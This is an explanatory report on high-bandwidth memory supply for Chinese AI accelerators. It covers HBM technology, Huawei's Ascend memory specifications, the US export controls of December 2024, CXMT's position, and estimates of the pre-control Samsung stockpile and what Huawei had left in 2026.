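# High-bandwidth memory supply for Chinese AI accelerators through 2030

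## What is high-bandwidth memory, and why do AI accelerators need it?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips connected to a processor through a very wide interface. Accelerators, the chip packages that train and run large AI models, usually carry several of these stacks next to their processors. HBM now makes up half the production cost of an AI chip, according to *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026), and three companies outside China produce 97% of the world's HBM wafers.

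Since December 2024 the United States has restricted the sale of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. Chinese firms can still design accelerators, but the number they can finish in a year depends on how much HBM they can make, import or take from stockpiles. The research group Epoch AI thinks HBM is what limits Huawei's output in the near term, and expects the weakness of the individual chips to matter more from about 2028. Most of the figures used to estimate how many accelerators a year the HBM supply can support through 2030 come from a handful of analysts and from unnamed sources, and they often conflict.

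A few companies recur throughout this report. Huawei, a Shenzhen electronics company, designs the Ascend accelerators and has the largest market share of any Chinese designer. Cambricon is a smaller company that specializes in AI chips, and T-Head is the chip design arm of the internet company Alibaba. SMIC is China's leading contract chipmaker and makes processor dies for Huawei. CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies) is China's largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and has begun to produce HBM. XMC, in Wuhan, is also entering the HBM market, and Epoch AI estimates its HBM output at a tenth of CXMT's. The three foreign producers are SK Hynix, the market leader, and Samsung, both of South Korea, and Micron, of Boise, Idaho.

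### How a stack is built

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) stores each bit as an electric charge in a microscopic capacitor, with a transistor as its switch. The charge leaks away within a fraction of a second, so the chip has to keep refreshing it. A factory prints many identical memory circuits on a silicon wafer, then cuts the wafer into individual chips, called dies. In a laptop or server, these dies sit in their own packages, some distance from the processor, and data crosses the circuit board through a fairly narrow channel.

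HBM uses the same kind of storage cell as conventional DRAM but stacks the chips vertically. The manufacturer thins the DRAM dies, stacks eight or twelve of them (called an 8-high or 12-high stack), and links them with through-silicon vias (TSVs), which are vertical copper connections running through the silicon. A logic chip at the bottom, called the base die, manages traffic between the memory and the processor. HBM grew out of work at the American chip designer AMD in the mid-2000s. AMD's partner SK Hynix produced the first HBM chip in December 2013, and Nvidia adopted the technology for data centres in 2016.

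Manufacturers then mount the finished stack beside the processor on an interposer, a thin layer, usually of silicon, that carries dense copper wiring. The processor and stack are close enough for thousands of fine wires to connect them, far more than a circuit board could hold. The short distance also saves power. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator combines two large processor dies with eight memory stacks in one package.

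The stack remains a separate product until this last step, which is why governments can restrict it separately and why companies can hoard it.

It also means that supply can be counted in dies, stacks or accelerators, and published estimates sometimes mix these up. Grunewald and Akula expected Chinese makers to produce about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for some 600,000 accelerators with eight stacks each, if 70% of the packages worked. That accelerator figure is correct only if the 7 million are stacks (7 million × 0.7 ÷ 8 ≈ 610,000). In 8-high stacks, 7 million dies would be enough for fewer than 80,000 accelerators.

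### Generations of HBM

Each generation of HBM brings more bandwidth (data delivered per second) and usually more capacity. A stack's bandwidth is the number of data connections in its interface multiplied by the speed of each. An HBM3 stack, with 1,024 connections at 6.4 gigabits per second, therefore delivers 6,554 gigabits, or about 819 gigabytes (GB), per second. The table gives typical values from industry standards and manufacturers' specifications.

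| Generation | Connections × speed of each | Typical capacity per stack | Bandwidth per stack | Position of the makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | 1,024 × 3.2–3.6 Gb/s | 16 GB (8-high) | 0.41–0.46 TB/s | Older Samsung stock, used in the Ascend 910C |
| HBM3 | 1,024 × 6.4 Gb/s | 16 GB (8-high), 24 GB (12-high) | 0.82 TB/s | CXMT is attempting this generation |
| HBM3E | 1,024 × 9.2–9.8 Gb/s | 24 GB (8-high), 36 GB (12-high) | about 1.2 TB/s | Korean makers sell it in volume |
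| HBM4 | 2,048 × 8 Gb/s or more | 36 GB (12-high), 48 GB (16-high) | 2 TB/s or more | Korean makers' newest product |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's 2026 production to consist mainly of two frontier accelerators: Blackwell Ultra, which has 8 terabytes per second (TB/s) of memory bandwidth, and Rubin, which has 22 TB/s. Rubin has eight memory stacks, so each must supply 2.75 TB/s, which only HBM4 can do.

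CXMT started much further behind. In February 2026, Grunewald and Akula wrote that it was making second-generation HBM, comparable to what Korean companies first produced in 2016. They said it was skipping a generation to reach a product three to four years behind the leaders. Epoch AI also places Chinese HBM two generations behind.

### Why bandwidth matters: prefill and decode

Processor speed has grown much faster than memory speed. William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the "memory wall" in 1994, and language models are a particularly clear example of it.

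A language model consists of billions of learned numbers, called weights, and processes text in short pieces called tokens. It answers a request in two stages. In the first, prefill, the accelerator processes all the tokens in the user's prompt in parallel. It uses each weight it reads from memory in calculations for thousands of tokens, so the speed of its arithmetic units limits how fast prefill runs. In the second stage, decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For every new token, the accelerator must read the weights again, along with the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier text. It does little arithmetic per byte read, so decode is limited by memory bandwidth.

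Take a model of 80 billion weights at one byte each. It occupies 80 GB and fits on a single accelerator of either version of Huawei's current Ascend 950. The 950DT has a bandwidth of 4 TB/s and the 950PR 1.6 TB/s. One complete reading of the weights takes

- 80 GB ÷ 4,000 GB/s = 0.020 seconds at 4 TB/s;
- 80 GB ÷ 1,600 GB/s = 0.050 seconds at 1.6 TB/s.

For a single user, then, the first accelerator can write at most 50 tokens a second and the second at most 20, however fast their processors are. Real speeds are lower because no chip sustains its peak rates. Many recent models use only part of their weights for each token, which shortens the time per token on both accelerators but leaves the ratio between them at 2.5.

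Operators reduce the problem by serving many users together, so that each read of the weights produces a token for every user. Each token needs about two operations per weight, or 160 billion in this case, which take 0.16 milliseconds at Huawei's advertised rate of 1 petaFLOPS (a million billion operations per second). Computing the tokens takes as long as reading the weights when there are about 125 simultaneous users on the 950DT, or about 310 on the 950PR. With fewer users, some of the processor's computing capacity goes unused.

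Memory capacity also limits how many users an accelerator can serve at once, because each user needs a separate KV cache. This model leaves 16 GB for all the caches on a 96 GB accelerator and 64 GB, four times as much, on a 144 GB one.

Prefill depends much less on memory speed. A 10,000-token prompt requires about 1.6 seconds of arithmetic at the same peak rate, compared with 0.02 or 0.05 seconds for reading from memory. An accelerator with cheap, slow memory therefore loses little speed at this stage, and Huawei has designed its product line around this difference between prefill and decode.

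Training needs both memory capacity and bandwidth. Besides the weights, the accelerators must hold a correction for each weight, the running averages that the training method keeps, and intermediate results from the text they are processing. A common recipe takes about 16 bytes per weight, not counting the intermediate results. The 80-billion-weight model would need 1,280 GB, or at least fourteen 96 GB accelerators. The accelerators read and rewrite much of that data at every training step.

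### The memory on Huawei's accelerators

In his keynote speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei's Eric Xu (2025) announced two versions of the Ascend 950 that share a processor die but use different memory. The 950PR, for prefill and recommendation systems, uses a memory called HiBL 1.0. The 950DT, for decode and training, uses the faster HiZQ 2.0. Xu described both memories as Huawei's own HBM, though Epoch AI thinks HiBL 1.0 is probably closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones.

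| Accelerator | Available | Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | before 2025 | HBM2E, probably four 16 GB stacks | 64 GB | about 1.6 TB/s |
| 910C | early 2025 | Samsung or SK Hynix HBM, eight 16 GB stacks | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| 950PR | early 2026 | HiBL 1.0 | 128 GB (or 112 GB) | 1.6 TB/s (or 1.4 TB/s) |
| 950DT | late 2026 | HiZQ 2.0, four stacks | 144 GB or 96 GB | 4 TB/s |
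| 960 | announced for 2027 | Huawei's own HBM | 288 GB | 8–9.6 TB/s |
| 970 | announced for 2028 | Huawei's own HBM | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |

Some entries in the table are better supported than others. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, established from technical documents that the 910B's memory was newer, larger and faster than that of the first Ascend 910. The 910B's bandwidth in the table is inferred from a report by the market researcher TrendForce (2025) that the 910C joins two 910B chips and reaches 3.2 TB/s. One 910B should have half of that, 1.6 TB/s, which is also what four HBM2E stacks at 0.4 TB/s each would give.

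The 950PR comes in two grades, according to computing specialist Glenn Lockwood, who cites Huawei's technical white paper. The lower grade, with 112 GB of memory, went on sale first, in an accelerator card whose March 2026 launch TrendForce covered. Even the higher grade has only half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C, though it has the same capacity.

The 950DT is the accelerator that Chinese HBM is meant to supply. Xu promised 144 GB of memory, but the specifications Huawei now publishes for its Atlas 950 cabinet list 64 accelerators with 96 GB each, with bandwidth unchanged at 4 TB/s. Epoch AI takes this to mean that each accelerator uses four 8-high stacks instead of four 12-high ones, which would be closer to what CXMT can make now. A defective stack is unlikely to explain the change, because the three remaining 12-high stacks would provide 108 GB and only 3 TB/s.

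The bandwidth is still hard to reach. Each of the four stacks must deliver 1 TB/s, and standard HBM3 delivers 0.82 TB/s. Unless HiZQ 2.0 has a wider interface than the standard, CXMT's stacks would have to run about a fifth faster than standard HBM3.

The two later generations exist only as announcements. Xu said the 960 would double the 950's capacity and bandwidth, which gives 288 GB and 8 TB/s, but the Tom's Hardware table of the same roadmap lists 9.6 TB/s for the 960 and 14.4 TB/s for the 970.

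The analyst Jon Peddie (2026) reported in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that in September 2026 Huawei split the 960 into two versions and brought the training version forward by nine months, while admitting that supply could not keep up. Lockwood gives the new dates as the first quarter of 2027 for the 960DT and the third for the 960PR. He also reports a planned system of up to 4,096 Ascend 960s with up to 1 petabyte of HBM. That is around 250 GB per accelerator, so either Huawei rounded the total down or some versions will carry less than 288 GB.

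These specifications turn a supply of memory into a number of accelerators:

accelerators = usable stacks × packaging yield ÷ stacks per accelerator

Packaging yield is the share of accelerators that still work after assembly. Epoch AI assumes 80% for the 910C. At that rate, a million stacks would make 100,000 910Cs, which use eight stacks each, or 200,000 950DTs, which use four. But the two chips' stacks are not interchangeable. A 16 GB HBM2E stack from the old Samsung stock has too little capacity and speed for a 950DT, so a combined total of all stacks can be misleading.

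### Counting in H100-equivalents

Accelerators vary so much in computing power that counting them doesn't show how much China gains. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI divides an accelerator's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1,979 teraFLOPS (1.979 petaFLOPS). The 910C doesn't natively support 8-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI divides its 16-bit rate by the H100's 16-bit rate of 989 teraFLOPS.

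On this measure, the 910C, at about 800 teraFLOPS, counts as 0.8 of an H100, while the newer Ascend 950, at 1 petaFLOPS, counts as only 0.5. Huawei gave the 950 much smaller processor dies, probably because SMIC can make small dies with fewer defects. Many of the units on sale also fall short of the advertised petaFLOPS. The two grades of 950PR in the white paper reach 919 and 804 teraFLOPS, or 0.46 and 0.41 of an H100. Huawei's figures for the Atlas 950 cabinet also imply 919 teraFLOPS per 950DT.

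The measure does not include memory. A 950PR and a 950DT with equal processors get the same score, even though the 950DT can generate an answer for a single user two and a half times as fast. Epoch AI therefore also compares accelerators by memory bandwidth, and Huawei comes somewhat closer to Nvidia in that comparison.

When memory is the scarce input, total computing power depends on how much each terabyte of it supports. A terabyte of HBM supports about 6.3 H100-equivalents in the 910C, about 5.3 in the 96 GB version of the 950DT, and 3.5 in the 144 GB version. If Huawei builds the 960 as announced, with twice the computing power of the 950 and 288 GB of HBM, it would also provide 3.5 H100-equivalents per terabyte, about a third less than the 96 GB 950DT.

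## What do the US controls on high-bandwidth memory forbid?

Since 31 December 2024, any company has needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to send HBM stacks to China, and the department will normally refuse if the buyer is Chinese. The requirement applies to South Korean producers as well as American ones. It also covers shipments to Chinese companies abroad, such as a Huawei subsidiary in another country.

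The US Commerce Department announced the rule on 2 December 2024. The full text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), appeared in the Federal Register three days later. The Bureau, which administers US export controls, said that China's own accelerators relied on imported HBM and that it wanted to slow their production. Exporters had until 31 December to comply, and shipments already on their way on 6 January 2025 could still arrive until 3 February. Chinese companies bought heavily in the meantime.

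### Where the threshold lies

The rule does not refer to generations of HBM. It relies on a measure called memory bandwidth density:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area in mm²

A stack needs a licence if its bandwidth divided by its area is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. If the stack has its own package, the exporter uses the package's area. The US Bureau of Industry and Security chose density over plain bandwidth because accelerator designers could have got round a bandwidth limit by using more, smaller stacks. It set the threshold to cover HBM but not the DRAM in consumer devices, so this control does not restrict foreign LPDDR.

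SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* gives the storage density of SK Hynix's HBM3 as 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre. A 16-gigabit die therefore covers about 100 mm², and a stack of such dies has roughly the same footprint however high it is. If an HBM2E stack is about the same size, the two generations compare as follows:

- HBM3: 819 GB/s ÷ 100 mm² ≈ 8.2
- HBM2E: 410 to 461 GB/s ÷ 100 mm² ≈ 4.1 to 4.6

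Both are well over the limit. Even the slower HBM2E stack would have to cover 205 mm², twice the assumed area, to escape it.

The US controls cover HBM2E as well as more advanced high-bandwidth memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security stated in the rule that all HBM stacks then in production exceeded the control threshold. Huawei therefore cannot legally replenish the old Samsung HBM2E that it puts in the 910C. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that the controls covered anything more advanced than HBM2E, but their firm, the semiconductor research company SemiAnalysis, has elsewhere counted HBM2E as covered.

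### The exceptions

Stacks below a second threshold, 3.3 GB/s per mm², can qualify for export without an individual licence. HBM2, the generation before HBM2E, delivers up to 307 GB/s per stack, or about 3.1 GB/s per mm² assuming the same area, so it can qualify, but HBM2E and newer generations would not.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* sets strict conditions even for the older stacks. The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or an allied country. The chip's designer must buy the stacks without going through a distributor, and the exporter must ship them straight to the packaging plant. Unless an American or allied company runs that plant, the finished chips must go back to the exporter, who counts the stacks inside them. If more than 1% are unaccounted for, the exporter must resolve the discrepancy before shipping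 again, or report it within 60 days.

The finished chips must also stay below the US limits on computing power. The main limit is a "total processing performance" of 4,800, which is the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each input. Huawei's 910C scores about 12,800 (800 × 16) and the Ascend 950 about 8,000 (1,000 × 8), so the exception covers neither chip.

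The controls are more lenient towards foreign companies with operations in China. The Bureau presumes it will approve their licence applications but deny those for Chinese buyers. A temporary general licence also lets these companies assemble and test products containing HBM in China for customers elsewhere. That licence expires on 31 December 2026 under the December 2024 text.

### Why the rule binds Samsung and SK Hynix

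Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over some goods that foreign companies make abroad using American technology, software or tools. The December 2024 rule brought HBM under an existing version of it for advanced computing chips, and the law firm Thompson Hine confirms that the control therefore covers HBM made abroad.

In practice, it is hard to argue that a factory falls outside the HBM controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security said, when explaining a parallel rule for chipmaking tools, that American equipment was so common in chip factories that exporters should presume any chip had passed through at least one American machine. Many allied countries are exempt from the tool controls, but none of them is exempt from the HBM controls.

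### Memory already joined to a processor

The HBM control applies to stacks sold separately. Once a manufacturer packages them with a processor, the finished accelerator is subject to older limits on computing power, regardless of its memory. HBM can therefore enter China legally inside an accelerator that the US permits. Grunewald and Akula note that the Trump administration decided to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200, which has much more memory bandwidth than Chinese accelerators.

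A seller could abuse this distinction by attaching several stacks to a trivial processor and letting the buyer remove them. Taiwanese companies reportedly did this in late 2024 and early 2025, and Grunewald and Akula call it a loophole. But the rule exempts a package only if its "dominant function" is processing, and it expressly controls HBM fixed to a chip that merely manages the connection. Patel and colleagues describe the processors in the Taiwanese packages as non-functional. If so, the packages probably still counted as restricted HBM, and the failure was in enforcement.

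### Limits on the tools for making HBM

The Bureau also tried to stop China from making its own HBM. The rule added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). Several of these controls concern steps in producing DRAM dies and stacks.

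| Step | Equipment covered | Buyers for whom the exporter needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Etching holes for TSVs | Machines that make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, quickly and evenly | All in China |
| Exposing the TSVs from the back of a thinned wafer | Etchers that correct for uneven thickness and detect when to stop | All in China |
| Etching the capacitors of DRAM cells | Machines that make holes under 40 nanometres wide and over 30 times as deep | "Footnote 5" companies |
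| Insulating those capacitors | Machines that deposit special insulating films in very deep, narrow holes | "Footnote 5" companies |

"Footnote 5" marks some entries on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign companies that suppliers may not serve without a licence. Morgan Lewis counted 16 such entries. CXMT was not added to the list, so the narrower requirement does not apply to its suppliers.

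CXMT's factories face a separate restriction that does not depend on any list. Suppliers need a licence to equip a Chinese plant that makes "advanced-node" chips, and in December 2024 the Bureau rewrote the definition of advanced DRAM to include HBM. One test was a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre of footprint. A single HBM3 die, at 0.16, is below that threshold, but a 16 GB stack holds 128 gigabits on about 100 mm², or 1.28 per square millimetre. The threshold comes from the original December rule, which the Bureau amended in January 2025, according to FR Tracker. The Bureau also told exporters to treat physically connected buildings as one plant unless they can show otherwise, which makes it harder to supply an HBM line through an ordinary DRAM line in a connected building.

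The controls leave out some important equipment. Grunewald and Akula give the example of tools for hybrid bonding, which joins dies directly and makes stacks thinner. They expect future generations of HBM to need it. Patel and colleagues say advanced bonding machines from Hanmi, a South Korean company, are restricted, but that CXMT could run older ones more slowly at little extra cost.

### Japanese, Dutch and South Korean suppliers

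The tool controls apply to foreign machines that contain even one chip made with American technology, as nearly all do. But the Bureau exempted suppliers in 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, on the grounds that their governments could impose controls themselves. A Japanese company selling a TSV etcher to China therefore has to follow only Japanese law. South Korea is not on the list, so a Korean company needs a US licence for the same sale unless its own government has adopted an equivalent control.

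Japanese export control law is weaker than US law. Grunewald and Akula say that it lacks the broad US powers to restrict sales to particular companies. According to Patel and colleagues, Japan and the Netherlands often take six months to match a new US control, if they match it at all, and neither controls re-exports through third countries. They said that, as of September 2025, CXMT could still buy leading TSV equipment from Japanese suppliers. This gap is serious because CXMT needs that equipment to convert DRAM production lines to HBM.

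Informal agreements let Japanese and Dutch companies keep selling China older immersion lithography machines, which print the circuits. Chinese factories can use these machines to print finer patterns by exposing each layer several times, but this is slower and causes more defects.

### CXMT's legal status

CXMT is on a US blacklist that does not stop it from buying tools. In January 2025 the Defense Department put it on the Section 1260H list, which names companies the department considers linked to the Chinese military. The listing bars the Pentagon from contracting directly with CXMT, and further restrictions could follow from June 2027, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over Chinese military company designation* (2026). Customers, banks and suppliers may also avoid doing business with CXMT. Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026)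 adds that a listed company may be more likely to be put on a Treasury Department list of Chinese military-industrial companies.

An updated version of the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, posted on the Federal Register website on 13 February 2026, appeared to have dropped CXMT. Caixin Global's *Pentagon Retracts Chinese Military Companies List Twice in Two Days* (2026) reports that it was taken down about half an hour later and reappeared briefly the next day. The final list of 8 June kept CXMT, which WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) identifies as part of the main difference between the two versions. In August CXMT sued to have its name removed, arguing that it makes its DRAM for civilian and commercial use.

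Being added to the Commerce Department's Entity List would hurt CXMT much more, because American suppliers would need licences that are hard to get. CXMT was still not on the list in February 2026, when Grunewald and Akula called for it to be added. They attribute the omission to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, a toolmaker that earns 45% of its revenue in China. The Bureau reportedly considered listing CXMT in May 2025, but seems to have shelved the idea for diplomatic reasons.

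### Beijing's request and the rules in late 2026

During the 2025 trade talks, Chinese officials asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM and the related tools. Patel and colleagues, who reported the request that September, noted that Beijing did not also ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker. They took this as a sign that China, too, saw memory as its main bottleneck. The request is weak evidence by itself, since officials may have left out whatever they had no hope of getting, but it is consistent with the production estimates.

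In November 2025, the US made a separate concession by suspending for a year a rule that would have extended Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries majority-owned by a listed company.

The Commerce Department's next large chip rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The official summary in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes measures on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, on accelerator exports to five countries with a high risk of diversion, and on chip factories' checks of their customers. The rule also formally repeals an earlier rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips. None of these measures loosens or tightens the controls on HBM stacks or memory tools. Proposals to tighten those controls come mostly from outside the government.

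### The dispute over tighter controls

Patel and colleagues want the US government to put CXMT on the Entity List and to extend restrictions to the Chinese packaging companies that could stack HBM for it. In September 2025 they forecast that an HBM shortage would limit Huawei to about 300,000 910Cs in 2026, compared with more than 5 million without the shortage. The 5 million figure assumes that SMIC would give Huawei as much capacity as Huawei wanted, so it probably overstates the effect of the controls, though even a fraction of the difference would be large.

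Grunewald and Akula propose further controls on tools, covering hybrid bonders and the machines that align and separate dies, along with a Dutch ban on servicing lithography machines already in China. As a last resort, they would revoke Japan's exemption. They also want future rules to take effect with almost no notice, even though this would mean acting before every ally has agreed. These measures would take time to have an effect because, according to one analysis they cite, CXMT already has enough equipment for its HBM production through 2026 or 2027.

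Opponents argue that the controls speed up the Chinese industry they are meant to slow. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made this case about US chip controls in general in May 2025, calling them a failure that had given Chinese companies more determination and government support. Nvidia has an interest in selling to China, but the argument is plausible for memory because Huawei, without Samsung's stacks, has a strong reason to buy CXMT's, even if they are worse. But the Bureau of Industry and Security points out that Chinese leaders had sought an independent chip industry for decades, which suggests that CXMT would have tried to make HBM anyway. The controls may have made CXMT start sooner while also making the tools harder to get, and nobody can know how fast it would have moved without them.

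The Trump administration has used a related argument to justify selling the H200, that Chinese companies will have less reason to buy Huawei's accelerators if they can buy good American ones. Grunewald and Akula reply that this strategy depends on strict HBM controls, because imported H200s compete with Huawei's accelerators, while imported HBM helps Huawei build more of them.

The other main objection is the cost to allied companies, which Japan has pressed hardest, on behalf of Tokyo Electron. Several other Japanese toolmakers also earn well over 40% of their revenue in China, according to Patel and colleagues. They add that when allies are slow to follow a US control, Japanese companies can charge Chinese buyers extra for rushed orders while American competitors are shut out. Memory makers have less to lose from the ban on selling stacks, for now, because demand from the rest of the AI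 industry is so strong that they have moved production from ordinary DRAM to HBM.

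## How much foreign memory was stockpiled before the controls, and how much is left?

Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign HBM stacks, most of them from Samsung. They bought more than half in the last weeks before the US controls took effect at the end of 2024. Huawei has since used most of its share. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei entered 2026 with enough for about 280,000 more Ascend 910Cs, but modest changes to the assumptions cut that number to almost nothing or double it.

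The 13 million figure comes from SemiAnalysis. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that Samsung had directly supplied 11.4 million stacks, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline. Other producers and other routes accounted for the remaining 1.6 million. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs if no package failed, or 1.3 million at the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes.

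### Why Samsung had stacks to sell

HBM was scarce in 2024, and Samsung was the one large producer with much to spare. SK Hynix had sold all of its output for 2024 and almost all for 2025, according to an August 2024 Reuters report that appeared in Dawn as *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024). Micron had stopped selling HBM to China in 2023. Samsung had struggled to meet the requirements of Nvidia, the largest buyer, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Samsung warns of slow AI chip sales in 1Q* (2025). Its 8-high HBM3E did not pass Nvidia's tests until December 2024, as Bloomberg reported at the time. Chinese companies mostly wanted the older HBM2E, which Samsung could make and which American customers no longer needed for their newest accelerators.

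These sales were largely legal. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the think tank CSIS, explains that no country-wide control covered HBM before December 2024, and that the existing limits on particular users and uses had little strategic effect. However, Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, and Patel and colleagues say that Samsung's Chinese customers passed the stacks on to it. Samsung's sales records would therefore not show how much Huawei received.

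Chinese buyers had months of warning before the controls. Reuters' sources said that Huawei, Baidu and others had increased their HBM purchases from early 2024, and that China provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year. Around the start of August, Reuters also reported that Washington was preparing to restrict HBM, and expected the rules that month. The rules came on 2 December, which gave Chinese companies four more months to buy. Patel and colleagues blame the US government and the press for publicizing the controls so far ahead.

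### Does other evidence support the estimate?

Nobody else appears to have counted the stacks independently. Epoch AI starts from the same 13 million, and Grunewald and Akula repeat the 7 million, adding that those stacks were probably worth more than $1 billion. But trade data and Samsung's results give some idea of whether numbers this large are possible.

Samsung's HBM revenue in the fourth quarter of 2024 was 1.9 times that of the third, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung earnings sink amid slow transition to AI chips* (2025). The company then warned of weak sales in the first quarter of 2025, citing the export controls and customers waiting for its improved HBM3E. A rush to buy before the controls would produce a jump followed by a slump. But Samsung also said that fourth-quarter HBM revenue was slightly below its expectations, partly for geopolitical reasons, which fits less well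 with record sales to China.

A rough estimate of Samsung's volumes allows a closer check. Chiang and Strom, in *SK Hynix, Samsung see exports of multi-chip packages fall in January 2025*, cite industry observers who put its HBM supply at just over 2 billion "GB" in the fourth quarter and perhaps 1 billion in the next. The unit must be gigabits. Two billion gigabytes would have cost $30 billion at $15 each, the price Epoch AI uses for smuggled HBM, while Samsung's entire chip division had sales of about $21 billion that quarter. Converted to gigabytes and then to 16 GB stacks, the estimate becomes:

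- fourth-quarter supply: 2 billion gigabits ÷ 8 = 250 million GB, or about 15.6 million stacks;
- SemiAnalysis's 7 million stacks: 112 million GB, or about 45% of that supply.

That is a high share for China, but a believable one if Chinese companies were hoarding. It is harder to believe that Samsung sent China all 7 million stacks in December. Samsung would have supplied about 5.2 million stacks to all its customers in an average month of that quarter, so it would have had to draw on inventory or deliver very unevenly. Patel and colleagues also write that Samsung exported as much as it could to China "in that one quarter", and 7 million stacks is more plausible over a quarter than over a month.

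Korean trade data support the same conclusion, though less precisely. KED Global's *SK Hynix's HBM exports plummet, now susceptible to seasonal demand* (2025) reports exports of multi-chip packages, a category that includes both HBM and phone memory. Exports from Samsung's plants fell by 62.3% between December 2024 and January 2025, compared with 29.8% for SK Hynix, which depended less on Chinese buyers. Exports to Taiwan, where TSMC assembles Nvidia's accelerators, also fell by half, so the end of sales to China can explain only part of Samsung's decline.

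South Korea's chip exports to China fell 22.5% year on year in January 2025 and 31.8% in February. Silicon UK's *South Korea Sees China Chip Exports Slump* attributes this largely to the HBM controls, although the Korean government also cited falling prices for conventional memory. The drop from early 2024 levels suggests that China was already buying a lot of HBM then, as Reuters' sources said.

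The best physical evidence comes from the research firm TechInsights, which took apart several 910Cs. It found processor dies from TSMC and an older generation of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). GMX's *Huawei 'powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung'* identifies the memory as HBM2E. The teardown confirms which stacks Huawei was using, but a few samples cannot show how many of them it had.

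This evidence makes a stockpile of several million stacks very likely, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish 13 million from, say, 10 million. That difference greatly affects how much was left in 2026.

### How much Huawei had left in 2026

To calculate the remainder, Epoch AI assumes that every stockpiled stack held 16 GB and that 80% of the stacks went to Huawei. It then subtracts from Huawei's share the memory needed for about 300,000 910B and 610,000 910C accelerators, including memory lost in failed packages. It dates these accelerators to late 2024 and 2025.

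- Huawei's share: 13 million × 16 GB × 0.8 = 166.4 million GB
- Memory used: (300,000 × 64 GB + 610,000 × 128 GB) ÷ 0.8 = 121.6 million GB
- Memory left: 166.4 million − 121.6 million = 44.8 million GB, or 2.8 million stacks
- Possible 910Cs: 44.8 million GB × 0.8 ÷ 128 GB = 280,000

Those 280,000 accelerators would have the computing power of about 224,000 H100s, or of roughly 450,000 Ascend 950s.

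The remainder is a fairly small difference between two large numbers, so an error in either has a big effect on it. If the packaging yield was lower than 80%, Huawei used more stacks on the accelerators it has already made and will waste more of those it has left. The table applies Epoch AI's method to other values.

| Huawei's share of the 13 million stacks | 70% packaging yield | 80% packaging yield | 90% packaging yield |
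|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 36,000 | 150,000 | 264,000 |
| 80% | 150,000 | 280,000 | 410,000 |
| 90% | 264,000 | 410,000 | 556,000 |

Huawei's 80% share of the stockpile is an assumption. Epoch AI uses the same figure for smuggled stacks because, it says, Huawei accounts for about that much of China's domestic AI computing output. Huawei's share of the stockpile could be higher than its share of output, because it had the strongest reason to stockpile, or lower, because it had to obtain its stacks through other companies, which may have kept some.

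The estimate of how much is left depends just as much on the size of the original stockpile. If the stockpile were only Samsung's 11.4 million stacks, Epoch AI's method implies that enough would remain for about 150,000 910Cs. With 10 million stacks, enough would remain for 40,000, and with fewer than 9.5 million, Huawei would have run out before 2026.

Epoch AI raises its estimate from 280,000 to 430,000 by assuming that restricted stacks smuggled in during 2025 went into that year's 910Cs, so production used less of the older stock. This may count some stacks twice, because SemiAnalysis's total of 13 million already includes stacks that reached China by other "methods of shipment", and these may be the ones that came through Taiwanese companies after the deadline.

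### Why the old stacks do not suit the 950DT

Huawei cannot simply use its remaining HBM2E in the 950DT, which has room for only four stacks. Four HBM2E stacks would provide 64 GB and at most 1.8 TB/s, about the same as in a 910B, instead of at least 96 GB and 4 TB/s.

Epoch AI therefore assigns the whole remainder to the 910C. Huawei probably has enough suitable processor dies to use this memory. Each 910C needs two dies, so at an 80% packaging yield, 280,000 working accelerators would take about 700,000 dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls, and they expected this supply to last until about the middle of 2026. They also expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but thought Huawei would lack the memory to finish many of them.

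### Did the stockpile run out in 2025 or 2026?

Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of that year. Epoch AI, writing in 2026, estimates that Huawei will use up the stockpile during 2026. Their figures for the number of Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025 are nearly identical (805,000 and 800,000), so they don't explain the difference in timing.

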